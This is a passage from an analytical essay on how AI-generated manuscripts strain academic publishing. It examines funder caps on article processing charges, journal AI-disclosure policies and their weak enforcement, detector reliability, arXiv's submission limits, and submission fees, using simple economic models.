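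NIH has separately considered a cap on the number of research grants one investigator may hold at once, and NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) responds to public comments on it. A cap on grants held would weaken the loop in a way that a cap on applications does not, because a researcher already at the maximum would gain little from publishing more papers to win another grant. It would also stop some very productive laboratories from growing.

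### Whether grants should pay APCs

Funders can also make publishing harder for authors by refusing to cover its costs. In July 2025 NIH announced that it would cap the publication costs its grants could cover, starting in fiscal year 2026. The agency objected to the price of publishing, not the number of papers. It reported that one publishing group received over $2 million a year from NIH in subscriptions and tens of millions more in article processing charges. *NIH Releases Request for Information on Maximizing Research Funds* (Jorgenson, 2025), a post inviting comments on the cap, described the budget as "a zero-sum game" in which money for publishing competes with money for discoveries.

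NIH set out five options:

- pay no publication costs at all
- pay up to $2,000 per paper
- pay up to $2,000 per paper, or $3,000 if the journal pays its reviewers
- pay up to $20,000 or 0.8 percent of a grant's direct costs in total, whichever is greater
- combine that total with a limit of $6,000 per paper

Only a ban or a limit on total spending does much to discourage extra papers. If a grant pays up to $2,000 for every paper, a researcher can publish thirty as easily as three. If the grant has a total limit of $20,000 and the APC is $2,500, it covers eight papers. The researcher has to find other money for a ninth, and so has a reason to combine thin papers. The higher limit for journals that pay reviewers would address a different part of the problem by letting publishers recover some of the cost of paying them.

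FABBS (2025), a federation of associations in the behavioural and brain sciences, warned that publishers might respond to lower APCs by accepting more papers. The invented journal from earlier made $90,000 on 1,000 submissions, with an APC of $2,500 and a 10 percent acceptance rate. If it lowered its APC to $2,000 to meet a cap, it would have to accept 13.6 percent of submissions to make the same amount. The cap would also raise its break-even acceptance rate from 5.3 to 7.1 percent, so it would have less reason to handle the weakest classes of manuscript. The cap therefore gives the journal reasons both to accept more papers and to handle fewer weak ones, and which effect is stronger depends on whether it can find enough passable papers to accept.

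FABBS also feared that cheaper journals would raise their prices to the cap. If the most expensive journals kept their prices, only well-funded researchers could afford them. Nobody has been able to test these predictions, because NIH does not appear to have put a cap into force. Matinkhah's *NIH Proposes New Limits on Allowable Publication Costs* gave a proposed start date of 1 January 2026, but in August 2026 Shaw's *Ready to Publish?* still advised researchers at Northwestern University that federal grants could pay APCs.

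By then a much broader proposal had overtaken NIH's. On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the rules for federal grants, published *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). Grants may currently pay APCs by default, but Authors Alliance's *Grant Accounting as Publishing Policy* (2026) explains that the proposed rule would forbid this unless a law required the payment or the agency approved it case by case. According to the New York Academy of Sciences' *Comment on OMB Proposal* (2026), OMB reasons that publication is "not inherently necessary" to the aims of most grants and may serve researchers' reputations instead. The Academy replies that this misunderstands how science works. Publication does help researchers' reputations, which is the basis of the fourth premise, but other researchers can't check or build on results they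 never see.

Congress has barred OMB from completing the rule until 11 December 2026. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) says in its appeal *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) that NSF has removed the provisions it had taken solely from OMB's proposal, while other agencies are still writing parts of the rule into their own policies. Publication fees are a minor part of the dispute. Van Deelen (2026) reports in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that the rule would also give political appointees power over grant decisions and let agencies end active grants when their priorities change.

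A ban on paying APCs would conflict with the federal rule that grant-funded papers must be free to read on publication, since some publishers allow this only if the author pays for open access. Shaw describes authors' resulting choice between paying the fee, breaking the rule and finding another journal. One analysis estimates that NIH's version of the rule alone could cost researchers $104M a year in fees (Twenter, 2026, *NIH open-access rule could cost researchers $104M a year, analysis finds*). If grants could no longer cover those fees, some authors would use journals that don't charge them and others would ask their universities to pay.

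Experts cited by Library Learning Space (2026) doubt that the ban would reduce publishing costs much. Many universities already cover APCs through read-and-publish agreements, so their researchers would still not be billed. But the proposal might also leave universities with less money for these agreements. SPARC (2026), an organisation that campaigns for open access, notes that OMB would bar grants from paying for academic subscriptions too, which might stop universities from recovering library spending through grant overheads.

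Since January 2025, the Gates Foundation has required the researchers it funds to post their work as preprints and has stopped covering their APCs. They can still publish in a journal if it charges no fee or they find the money elsewhere. The policy removes one source of volume-based revenue for publishers and lets researchers share results without an APC. But it doesn't limit how many preprints they post, and preprint servers have to deal with any increase. The foundation funds too little of the world's research to change publishers' prices on its own.

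### Judging a few papers instead of counting them all

Funders' rules on APCs change the cost of publishing, but universities and governments could also reduce its rewards, for example by judging candidates only on their best five papers. Under a simple count, a fiftieth paper counts as much as the first. Under the five-paper limit, if each new paper is equally likely to rank anywhere among the author's work, the twentieth has a 25 percent chance of being among the best five and the fiftieth has a 10 percent chance.

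Extra papers would still have some value, because each is another chance at a good one, so an author who can produce them with almost no effort may keep trying. But the benefit of each extra paper shrinks quickly, and a paper that is plainly worse than the author's best five adds nothing.

There is some evidence from the UK that researchers and universities adapt to funding criteria, sometimes in ways nobody intended to reward. The government distributes research money to universities partly through a periodic national assessment, and it changed the criteria during the 1990s. In *UK Research Assessment Exercises*, Moed (2008) compared publication patterns before three rounds. Before the 1992 round, which asked for total publication counts, British researchers published many more articles. When the 1996 round shifted the emphasis to quality, they gradually placed more papers in highly cited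 journals. Before the 2001 round, universities had their staff co-author more papers, which increased the number who counted as active but not their joint output per person. Moed saw this as a partial return to quantity.

Cambridge University Press surveyed more than 3,000 researchers for an October 2025 report, and 81 percent agreed that growth in published research had put peer review under pressure. According to Times Higher Education's *Low-quality and AI-generated papers ‘could overwhelm publishing’* (2025), the report urges universities to "de-link academic success from publishing volume" and to give credit for data, software, teaching and peer review as well as articles. It also recommends trials of narrative CVs, in which candidates describe their contributions in prose instead of listing papers.

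The survey shows that many researchers see a problem, but it does not show that these remedies would solve it. A language model can now write a persuasive narrative CV for anyone, and a narrative is harder to check than a list of papers. Credit for data or software could create new counts to inflate, since models can write software too. Credit for reviewing looks more useful because it would reward work that is in short supply, but a university that merely counted reviews would encourage people to have a model write them.

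Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that universities begin by disclosing their publication bonuses and the journal lists they use in promotions. Disclosure would cost little and would let researchers repeat the business-school test using the actual rules rather than guesses about them. The editors also want committees to read candidates' papers and to stop expecting doctoral students to have top publications before their first job.

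### The time it takes to read

Reading applicants' papers takes the same expert time that journals are short of. Suppose 100 people apply for an academic post, each submits five papers, and three committee members each spend an hour on every paper. That takes 1,500 hours, most of a year's work for one person. Reading only the papers of ten shortlisted candidates takes 150 hours, but the committee still needs a quick way to choose the ten. If it uses publication counts, applicants have as much reason as before to lengthen their publication lists.

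For the 2021 round of the UK's national research assessment, now called the Research Excellence Framework, universities submitted an average of 2.5 pieces of work per full-time researcher. Even so, about 1,100 panel members had to judge 185,594 pieces, or more than 160 each if only one person read each piece. An official evaluation put the total cost at £471 million, or about £67 million for each year since the previous round. Most of this was for the universities' own preparations.

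Universities also have reason to hesitate over subjective judgements, in which Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge "legitimate equity concerns and legal risks". A rejected candidate can check and challenge a publication count, whereas a committee's opinion of someone's work can hide favouritism. Replacing counts with judgement might help well-connected candidates and hurt researchers at obscure universities.

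Fewer papers would mean less reviewing, which would offset at least some of the time spent on the shortlist. If a reviewed manuscript takes two people six hours each, the 150 hours spent on the shortlist would be fully offset if they led researchers to submit about 13 fewer such manuscripts. But the university spends those hours, while reviewers everywhere save time. Its own staff may also lose out if they write fewer papers and then apply for jobs at universities that still count them.

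## Is money the reason venues hold back?

A journal that rejects AI-generated papers shares the benefit with its competitors, as does a university that stops counting papers when it evaluates researchers. How much this matters depends on who gains from an AI-generated paper and who can stop it.

### One paper from start to finish

Suppose a researcher has Claude write a paper that repeats a known finding from a public health survey. The researcher spends 20 hours on it, valued at $20 an hour, and the university pays $2,000 for any paper in an indexed journal. The first journal sends the paper to two reviewers, who spend six hours each and recommend rejection. The researcher accepts a transfer to a sister journal, where two more reviewers spend six hours each and don't notice that the finding is already known. A grant pays the article processing charge. The publisher has the same costs as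 the invented journal used earlier, and a reviewer's time is worth $69 an hour.

| | Receives | Spends | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | $2,000 bonus | 20 hours, worth $400 | +$1,600 |
| Publisher | $2,500 APC | $200 on handling, $600 on publishing | +$1,700 |
| Four reviewers | Nothing | 24 hours, worth about $1,660 | −$1,660 |
| University | One more paper to report | $2,000 bonus | −$2,000 |
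| Funder | Nothing new | $2,500 APC | −$2,500 |

The bonus and the APC only move money from one party to another. The net cost of a paper from which readers learn nothing new is about $2,860, which covers the author's time, the reviewers' time and the publisher's $800.

The funder and the university lose the most, but neither sees the paper before publication. They can stop paying article processing charges or bonuses, though that also affects researchers who write good papers. A reviewer who declines saves six hours, and the editor then asks someone else.

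If the first editor had desk-rejected the paper, the publisher would have lost nothing and two reviewers would have saved 12 hours. But the author could still have accepted the transfer, so only the second editor could have kept the paper out of the publisher's journals. That rejection would have cost the publisher $1,900, the APC minus the cost of publication.

The publisher bears that loss, not the editor, so income affects the editor's decision only if the publisher influences the editor, for example by setting output targets or limiting what editors may enforce.

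Some publishers do seem to make editors feel financial pressure. The education journal *Learning, Media and Technology* received about 300 manuscripts a year five years ago and expects more than 2,000 this year. Its editors wrote in an editorial that their publisher is "very content with the increase in copy" and shows them performance figures every quarter, according to Belshaw (2026), in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*. The editors still want stricter rules, but Belshaw complains that nearly all their remedies, such as declarations and blacklists, target authors rather than the publisher.

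### Two competing journals

Imagine two similar journals that compete for authors and share reviewers. Each decides whether to restrict AI-generated papers, and its yearly earnings depend on what the other does:

| | The other stays open | The other restricts |
|---|---|---|
| This journal stays open | 10 | 13 or 11 |
| This journal restricts | 7 | 12 |

If a journal earns 13 by leaving a joint restriction, each journal does better by staying open whatever the other does. It earns 13 instead of 12 if the other restricts, and 10 instead of 7 if the other stays open. Both therefore stay open and earn 10, although each would earn 12 if both restricted. An agreement to restrict won't last unless someone enforces it, because each journal gains by breaking it.

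If leaving pays only 11, neither journal has a reason to break the agreement as long as it trusts the other to keep it. A journal that restricts alone earns 7, so restricting is worth the risk only if the journal thinks the other is more than 75 percent likely to restrict too. A penalty of 2 for leaving would turn the first situation into this one.

The more realistic figure depends on what happens to the papers that the strict journal turns away. An APC journal with reviewers to spare can accept some of them and profit, so 13 is plausible. If the papers overload its editors and annoy its reviewers, 11 is closer. Munger, for example, is now much less likely to review for journals that send out AI-written papers they should have desk-rejected. Neither figure may fit a subscription journal with a fixed number of pages, because it can gain by restricting even if other journals don't.

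Real journals also make this choice year after year. In the first version, a journal that leaves the agreement gains 1 in the first year but loses 2 in every later year if its rival responds by opening up too. A publisher that plans a few years ahead would therefore keep the agreement, provided its rival could tell when it had cheated. Cheating is hard to detect among thousands of journals, since a journal can keep a strict policy on its website and never apply it. Munger imagines a public dashboard that ranks journals by how much AI-generated text they publish, which would make such cheating easier to see.

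A journal might also not want to act alone because, as Bergstrom and Gross conjecture, making submission more burdensome will drive away its best authors and attract weaker ones. Suppose publication is worth $10,000 to an author and a journal introduces paperwork that takes $400 worth of time. Some authors leave, so the rest have a better chance of acceptance. A strong author's chance rises from 80 to 82 percent, which is worth only $200, so that author goes elsewhere. A weak author's chance rises from 10 to 18 percent, which is worth $800, so that author does the paperwork.

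Bergstrom and Gross have not proved this, and it applies best to burdens that fall equally on everyone. A rule against unchecked AI text adds little work for authors who already check what they submit. It could still drive away good authors if they had to save every prompt and draft in case an editor asked for them.

### What the big publishers allow

The five largest publishers (Elsevier, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis, Sage and Wiley) have similar rules on AI, according to Western University's *Scholarly publishers, authors, and the use of AI*. None accepts a language model as an author, and all hold the human authors responsible for the text. They do not ban the use of AI, but they expect authors to be open about it.

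Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026) lets authors use AI to summarise the literature, find gaps in it, generate ideas, organise a manuscript and improve the wording. Authors must declare this in a separate statement before the references, unless they only checked spelling, grammar and punctuation. They may not use AI to write whole sections without contributing anything themselves, to invent data, or to alter images such as microscope photographs. Elsevier may reject a manuscript with made-up references, but the policy states no penalty for failing to declare AI use.

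Elsevier reasons that responsible use matters more than whether authors used AI at all (Zhang, 2026, *Updated generative AI policies for journals*). Some journals are firmer about disclosure. Under one policy, reproduced in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading*, the journal can ask for authors' prompts and the model's output, and can reject or retract papers whose authors hid their use of AI.

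Very few journals ban AI-written text outright. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2026, PNAS) examined the policies of 5,114 highly cited journals. In January 2025, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy on AI-written text, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure, and bans were still rare. Restrictions may be more common in some fields. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 16 of 100 journals did not allow AI-generated content, although 93 allowed AI help with writing.

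### Whether anyone enforces the rules

Very few authors visibly comply with the disclosure rules. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing, or about 0.1 percent. The rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in early 2025. They estimate that by then about one in 40 papers with signs of AI writing disclosed it.

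The true disclosure rate is probably somewhat higher. He and Bu describe counting statements in the methods and acknowledgements sections, so they may have missed separate declarations like the one Elsevier requires. They also could not see what authors told editors in cover letters or submission forms. But they would have to have missed a great many declarations to close a gap of 40 to one.

AI writing grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. A critic objected that He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to affect published papers. He and Bu (2026) answer in *Reply to Wang* that they were describing the outcome, not estimating each policy's effect. A rule that allows AI and asks for disclosure gives authors no reason to use less of it, so the low disclosure rate is better evidence that the policies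 are failing.

Authors have little to gain by disclosing AI use. Belshaw mentions an Oxford University Press study in which almost half of authors thought disclosure would count against them. If nobody checks, an author who stays silent avoids that risk and faces no penalty. Stricter rules without checks could even make the problem worse by adding to the stigma.

Editors may not know what to do when they suspect that an author used AI without disclosing it. In 2025 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, held a discussion of AI. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) reports that editors there were unsure how to handle such cases, and that no uniform formal guidance existed.

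The most direct evidence that publishers prevent enforcement comes from Munger, who reported in December 2026 that some editors said their publishers had ruled it out. This is one person's account, and Munger doesn't name any journal or publisher or explain why they did so. The publishers might have been protecting their income, but they might also have feared false accusations.

The 500 papers Glynn identified contain leftover chatbot phrases that anyone can recognise without an AI detector. By late 2024, publishers had corrected very few of them. One journal issued an erratum but left in a sentence that began "As of my last knowledge update in September 2023". Doubts about detectors cannot explain this inaction. The wish for more APCs does not explain it well either, since the journals that charged had already collected the fee. Correcting an old paper takes staff time and brings in no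 revenue, which may be reason enough to leave it uncorrected.

The comparison of publishers by He and Bu fits the revenue explanation better. AI writing grew faster in journals where at least half the articles are open access. It was also more common at MDPI and Frontiers, which depend on article processing charges, than at Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley. But AI writing also grew faster among authors in non-English-speaking countries. If those authors publish more in open-access journals, that could explain part of the difference even if no journal lowered its standards.

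### Other reasons to hold back

AI detectors make mistakes, so a large publisher that relied on one could wrongly accuse many authors. Suppose a publisher receives 2 million human-written manuscripts and 300,000 AI-generated ones a year. Its detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the human-written manuscripts and catches 90 percent of the AI-generated ones. More than 99 percent of its flags would be correct, but it would still wrongly flag 2,000 human-written manuscripts a year.

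How serious a problem this is depends on the detector. *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct*, an article in the Council of Science Editors' magazine, describes detection software as often too unreliable for editors to use. Munger thinks the detector Pangram is nearly always right about ordinary chatbot prose, and it raised few false alarms on old abstracts at *Organization Science*. Unreliability is therefore becoming a weaker excuse for not using detectors, although authors who try to evade them may still succeed.

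Most journals allow AI-assisted writing, so even a perfect detector would not be enough for an editor to judge a paper. A high score shows that a model probably produced much of the text, but not whether the authors checked it or did the research properly. If the authors didn't declare using AI, the editor can show at most that they broke the disclosure rule.

Editors may also be barred from running a detector themselves. Elsevier forbids its academic editors to upload manuscripts to AI tools outside its own systems, to protect confidentiality and data. If the rule covers detectors such as Pangram, an Elsevier editor who suspects a paper is AI-generated has to rely on whatever checks the publisher provides. The rule legitimately protects authors, but it also lets the company that earns the APC control how much evidence its editors can get.

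Strict enforcement would be hardest on authors who write in a second language. Researchers He and Bu warn that their statistical method can mistake non-native or formulaic writing for AI text. Even when AI text is correctly identified, rejecting the paper can be unfair. A researcher in Brazil may write a paper in Portuguese and have a model translate it, which Elsevier allows if the author declares it. A journal that rejected every paper with a high AI score would reject this one but accept an equally good paper by a native speaker who didn't need help.

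Accusing an author of hidden AI use also carries legal risk. An editor who reports an author to their university is alleging misconduct, and if the editor is wrong, the author may complain or sue. Defending one case could cost a publisher far more than the $1,900 profit it makes on a paper, so even a publisher with no interest in publishing more papers has a reason to tell editors not to accuse anyone. Editors can still reject the paper on other grounds.

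arXiv reduces these risks by punishing only obvious carelessness. It requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output, such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's remarks left in the text, 404 Media reported. Nobody has to judge writing style, so careful authors who used AI for translation are safe. But authors can remove a chatbot's remarks in a minute. Research-integrity experts also doubt that arXiv can police the rule at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

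Some researchers think restrictions would hold back good science. Avasthi (2026), in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, argues that people using AI and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. On this view, arXiv's limit on submissions ties the pace of published science to volunteers' time, when the server should be finding ways to handle more submissions. The argument is strong against limits that ignore quality, but it does less to defend a journal that publishes unchecked work, because readers then have to find the errors themselves.

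Munger and a colleague, Drew Dimmery, propose that editors reject bad AI-written papers for poor quality alone. Editors already have full discretion, so they don't need a detector or proof of how the authors wrote the paper. Munger is editing a special issue of the *Journal of Quantitative Description* this way, assuming that authors use AI at every stage but requiring them to verify the results and write well. Dimmery worries that a detector built into a journal's procedures would stay there long after it stopped working well.

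This approach avoids most of the problems with accusations, and under it a journal with no special AI rules may still be doing its job. It works less well against a fluent paper that repeats a known result, and editors still have to read every submission. Elsevier defends its lenient policy on similar grounds, so the principle suits publishers who want more papers as well as editors who want fewer bad ones. A publisher that believed in this principle would give editors more time and support them when they rejected more papers.

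### Which venues have restricted submissions

If income explains why venues hold back, those that earn nothing from extra papers should be the first to restrict them. Four cases show how far this holds:

| Venue | What it lives on | Restrictions on AI-written or mass submissions | Recent growth in submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Universities, foundations and donors | Endorsement for newcomers, bans for unchecked AI output, a cap per author | Doubled in two years |
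| ICLR | Registrations and sponsors | Limits for new authors whose papers bring no qualified reviewer, rejection for made-up references | Roughly doubled in a year |
| Elsevier | Mostly subscriptions, with some APCs | Disclosure, with limits on certain uses | About 20% in a year |
| Open Library of Humanities | Libraries, with no APCs | Guidelines on acceptable use | Not known |

arXiv and ICLR do not depend on APCs, and both have restricted submissions more than Elsevier has. That fits the revenue explanation. But their submissions have also grown much faster, so they may simply have been overwhelmed.

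arXiv explains its own rules by workload. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writes that the server received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. The number rose again to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

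Physics Today reports that about 300 volunteers check arXiv's submissions, so September's total came to roughly 135 papers each. A former astrophysics moderator spent about 30 seconds on a typical paper, and at that rate 135 papers would take little more than an hour. But doubtful papers take much longer, and CERN Courier reports that the number held back for closer examination has grown even faster than the number rejected. The work is also spread unevenly, because submissions to arXiv's AI category have grown more than sixfold in two years.

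The Open Library of Humanities (OLH) is weak evidence against the revenue explanation. It has no article processing charges to protect, yet its rule on AI disclosure is fairly relaxed. The *OLH Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) does not require OLH journals to print an AI declaration with every article. This may be because the journals receive fewer AI-generated papers than arXiv, or because their editors trust their own judgement.

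The two explanations also overlap. An APC journal whose submissions double can use the extra fees to hire staff, whereas arXiv has to find another donor or ask its volunteers to do more. arXiv is therefore overloaded partly because more papers bring it no money. How much work a venue can handle before it has to restrict submissions depends on how it is funded.

The most useful cases for telling the explanations apart are APC journals with too few editors and reviewers, and journals without APCs that have plenty of both:

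| | Overloaded | Not overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises with papers published | Revenue explanation: stays open. Workload explanation: restricts | Both: stays open |
| Income does not rise with papers published | Both: restricts | Revenue explanation: free to restrict. Workload explanation: stays open |

arXiv falls in the bottom left, where both explanations give the same answer. The 27 journals that ban AI-written text would be a good place to start looking for other cases. If most of them charge no APCs, and equally busy journals that do charge have no such bans, the revenue explanation would gain support.

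Elsevier's policy covers both journals that charge an APC for each article and journals funded by subscriptions, so official policies within a large publisher reveal little about the effect of income. Any effect would have to show up in enforcement. Researchers could match the two kinds of journal by field and submissions per editor, then compare how often they act on papers with high AI-detection scores and no declaration of AI use. Journals that switch from APCs to library funding would allow a better test, because researchers could compare the same editors before and after the change.

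A publisher could also run a trial that gives randomly chosen journals a good detector, staff to check what it flags, and a promise to cover any legal costs. If editors then began to enforce the rules, cost and risk had probably held them back. If the publisher still told them not to, or they enforced the rules only at journals without APCs, it would be much harder to argue that revenue played no part.

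## Charging authors to submit

A submission fee makes authors pay for the handling of every manuscript they send in. This would give venues less reason to hold back, whether their concern is lost income or extra work. Most journals have never charged a submission fee, but a leading management journal introduced one in August 2025, and a second management journal and a large AI conference followed in 2026.

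### Paying for every attempt

Authors pay a submission fee on every attempt, so those with the lowest chance of acceptance pay the most per accepted paper. A $100 fee averages $200 per accepted paper for an author with a 50 percent chance of acceptance, and $2,000 for an author with a 5 percent chance. An APC costs both authors the same per accepted paper.

A fee also sets a minimum cost per submission that better language models can't reduce. In the earlier example, a university pays an author $2,000 for a paper in a particular journal. An author with a 5 percent chance of acceptance can expect $100 from submitting, so a $143 fee would lose them money on average, even if the manuscript took no time to write. An author with a 10 percent chance can expect $200 and might still submit.

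With a submission fee of f, the journal's surplus from the earlier formula becomes:

*S[f + a(p − m) − h]*

The hypothetical journal spends $100 handling each submission and accepts 10 percent, so $1,000 of each APC covers handling. With a $100 submission fee, the journal could cut its APC from $2,500 to $1,500 and still make $90,000 on 1,000 submissions. Accepting a doubtful paper would then bring in $900 after publishing costs instead of $1,900, so the journal would gain less by lowering its standards.

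The danger of a submission fee is that the journal can profit from rejections. If the fee is $143 and a desk rejection costs $20, the journal makes $123 on each desk-rejected paper. Ten thousand hopeless AI-generated manuscripts would earn it $1.23 million after those costs, so it would have no financial reason to discourage them. Reviewers wouldn't have to read these papers, but authors would be paying for little more than a brief look from an editor. Gans describes a similar forecast, in which journals raise their fees, most papers get a quick desk rejection and everyone pays more to take part.

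Authors who know their chances are tiny will stop paying, which limits the profit from submission fees, but many authors are overconfident. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey at a large computer science conference where the median author expected a 70 percent chance of acceptance, though the conference accepted only about 25 percent of papers.

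Refunding the fee after a desk rejection would remove the profit, but it would also remove much of the deterrent, because the weakest papers would cost the least to submit. With a $143 fee, an author whose paper has an 80 percent chance of desk rejection would expect to pay $29, while an author whose paper has a 20 percent chance would expect to pay $114.

### Fees at economics journals

Submission fees are already common in economics. In July 2026, Fourie used AI search agents to look up the charges at the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited papers. Of these, 113 (22.6 percent) charged a submission fee. The share was 68 percent among the top 50 and 2 percent among the bottom 50. The median fee was $143, and the average among fee-charging journals in the top 100 was $258.

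The count could be slightly too low. Only 42 journals stated that they had no fee, and for another 337 the agents found no mention of one. A second automated search of 146 of the records gave a different result for five. If all seven journals that Fourie could not classify charged a fee, the share would be 24 percent.

Existing fees have risen, but few journals have introduced new ones. Fourie matched 66 of the journals to a list from 2019 and found that 23 had raised their fee, one had lowered it, one had introduced a fee and two had dropped theirs. The comparison does not adjust for inflation, so some of the increases may be small in real terms.

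The census also offers a little evidence on whether APC income makes journals reluctant to deter authors. Among journals of similar rank at the same publisher, those with an APC were about 15 percentage points less likely to charge for submission. That fits the revenue explanation, because a journal paid on acceptance loses income when authors go elsewhere. But when Fourie does not account for the publisher, the gap is only 5 points, which could be due to chance. Some journals with an APC may also avoid submission fees because they think it unfair to charge authors twice.

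### Waiting as a price

Authors already pay for an attempt by waiting, and Fourie's model combines this cost with the fee. An author can try a journal or go straight to the next one down the ranking. Before any fee, trying the journal is worth:

*x = δ[C + a(V − C)] − C − cd*

An author will submit to a journal if the fee is at most *x*. Publishing there is worth *V*, the author can expect *C* from going to the next journal, and the chance of acceptance is *a*. The journal takes *d* months to decide, each month of waiting costs the author *c*, and a publication keeps a share *δ* of its value after the wait. Acceptance gains the author only the difference between *V* and *C*, because a rejected author can still try the next journal.

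In an invented example, publishing in the journal is worth $10,000 to an author (*V*) and the author's alternative is worth $6,000 (*C*). The journal takes six months to decide, and each month costs the author $50 and reduces the value of publication by 0.5 percent. For an author with a 25 percent chance of acceptance, trying the journal is worth 0.97 × $7,000 − $6,000 − $300, or $490. An instant decision would make it worth $1,000, so the wait costs this author $510. A free submission is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is at least 12 percent, and a $143 fee raises that threshold to 16 percent.

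Now suppose that the journal has enough reviewers for 80 percent of the papers it could receive, and that authors' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The journal then needs to deter everyone with less than a 20 percent chance. The fee required depends on how long authors wait:

| Time to decision | Cost of waiting to an author with a 20% chance | Fee needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $800 |
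| 3 months | $252 | $548 |
| 6 months | $504 | $296 |
| 12 months | $1,008 | $0 |

Waiting for a decision also deters authors from submitting, so a journal can charge less than the full $800. A 12-month delay alone deters more than enough of them. A journal with no fee may therefore be rationing its reviewers' time as strictly as one that charges $300, and a journal that speeds up its decisions may need to charge more.

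Delay is a wasteful way to ration reviewing because the months authors lose are of no use to anyone, whereas a journal can spend a submission fee on reviewing. Delay also does little to deter people who mass-produce papers, especially if desk rejections come within days.

A fee has the opposite weakness, since it hardly affects an author whose university pays it. This is one reason to combine fees with delays. Cotton's *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing* (2013) models an editor who chooses both. According to Lawford, Cotton finds that a mixture of moderate fees and delays screens authors best.

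In *One Prompt, One Paper*, Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026) derive the best fee and reviewing capacity for a journal as AI increases submissions. According to Achim, they conclude that well-chosen fees can prevent the extra submissions from making society worse off. A fee may also help if overload makes reviews less accurate, as it does in the model in *AI and Publication Commons* (2026), a working paper from the business school INSEAD.

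Finding the right fee is difficult because a journal would need to know how much its authors value a chance at publication, how many more would submit if submission were free, and how reviewers respond to pay. Fourie declines to give a dollar figure for the ideal fee because these data don't exist. Of the 200 highest-ranked outlets, only two had published their total number of referee reports.

Achim proposes a fee that rises with a paper's scope. In the earlier example, a weak researcher would gain the equivalent of 10 hours by imitating a strong one, and AI cut the extra work this takes from 10 hours to 5. A fee worth another 5 hours would restore the deterrent without giving reviewers longer papers to check. In a version of Achim's model with two kinds of researcher, such fees can achieve as much as an editor who sees quality directly, provided papers take little enough work to produce.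 Real editors would have to agree on how to measure scope, and authors might split a large study into several smaller papers with lower fees.

### Where the deterred papers go

A fee that shortens one journal's queue may lengthen another's. Fourie illustrates this with a paper that can try up to five journals in turn. If a share *r* of authors try again after each rejection, the expected number of attempts for a paper that nobody accepts is:

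*1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴*

Authors submit the paper an average of 1.94 times if half of those rejected try again each time, and five times if all of them do.

Suppose the first journal introduces a fee that deters authors from submitting 200 such papers, and half of authors try again after each rejection. Without the fee, they would have submitted those papers about 388 times in total. If they give up, all 388 submissions disappear. If they go straight to the second journal, they still make 375 submissions, so the fee saves other people almost no work.

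Fees would reduce submissions more if every journal charged them. At $143 each, five attempts would cost $715, and some authors would give up sooner. If the share who try again fell from 50 to 40 percent, the average number of attempts would fall from 1.94 to 1.65, or 15 percent. But the lower-ranked economics journals that receive rejected papers almost never charge. Small journals, where submissions are already growing fastest, would be the least able to cope with more papers diverted by fees elsewhere.

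Economics preprints have also grown more where posting is easier. In the year to June 2026, economics postings on arXiv grew by about 32 percent, Fourie reports, while the working-paper series of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which is open only to affiliated researchers, was roughly flat. However, the NBER's barrier is membership rather than a fee, and posting a preprint is not the same as submitting to a journal. Economists still lack data on where papers go after a journal raises its fee.

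### Paying reviewers from the fees

A journal could at least use the money to compensate its reviewers. If it passes on all its fee income, the payment per report is:

*w = f / (qk)*

Here *q* is the share of submissions that go to reviewers and *k* is the number of reports each reviewed paper receives. If the fee is $143, half of submissions go to reviewers and each reviewed paper receives 2.5 reports, the journal needs 1.25 reports per submission and can pay about $114 per report. Authors whose papers the editor desk-rejects help pay for reviewing the rest. If the journal sent out only 30 percent of submissions, as *Organization Science* did with its most AI-written ones, the payment would rise to $191.

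At six hours per report, $114 comes to $19 an hour. The fee would have to be about $313 to match the $250 that *Critical Care Medicine* offered, and about $518 to pay the $69 an hour that Aczel and colleagues use for a US reviewer. These sums leave nothing for handling costs or to cover authors who don't pay.

Fourie found only ten journals that reported paying referees in any form, and the trials of reviewer pay have not established how much extra reviewing such payments would produce.

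### The new charges

*Management Science* began charging $79 for each new submission in August 2025. In *Reinforcing Research Transparency at Management Science*, the editor, Loch (2025), says the fee is for checking authors' data and code, and does not mention AI. Volunteers could no longer keep up with the checks, and the backlog of accepted papers was growing.

Loch rejected a fee on acceptance for two reasons. It would not have applied to papers already in the backlog, so the journal would have waited years to recover its costs, and each accepted author would have had to pay much more than with a submission fee. At an acceptance rate of 10 percent, an acceptance fee would have to be $790 to raise as much as a $79 submission fee.

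Management Science keeps the submission fee when it desk-rejects a paper, according to its *Submission Fee FAQ*. Any surplus goes to the publishing programme of INFORMS, the society that owns the journal, so INFORMS could profit from rejections even though it has no shareholders. Editors and reviewers can't see who has paid, which at least prevents them from favouring paying authors.

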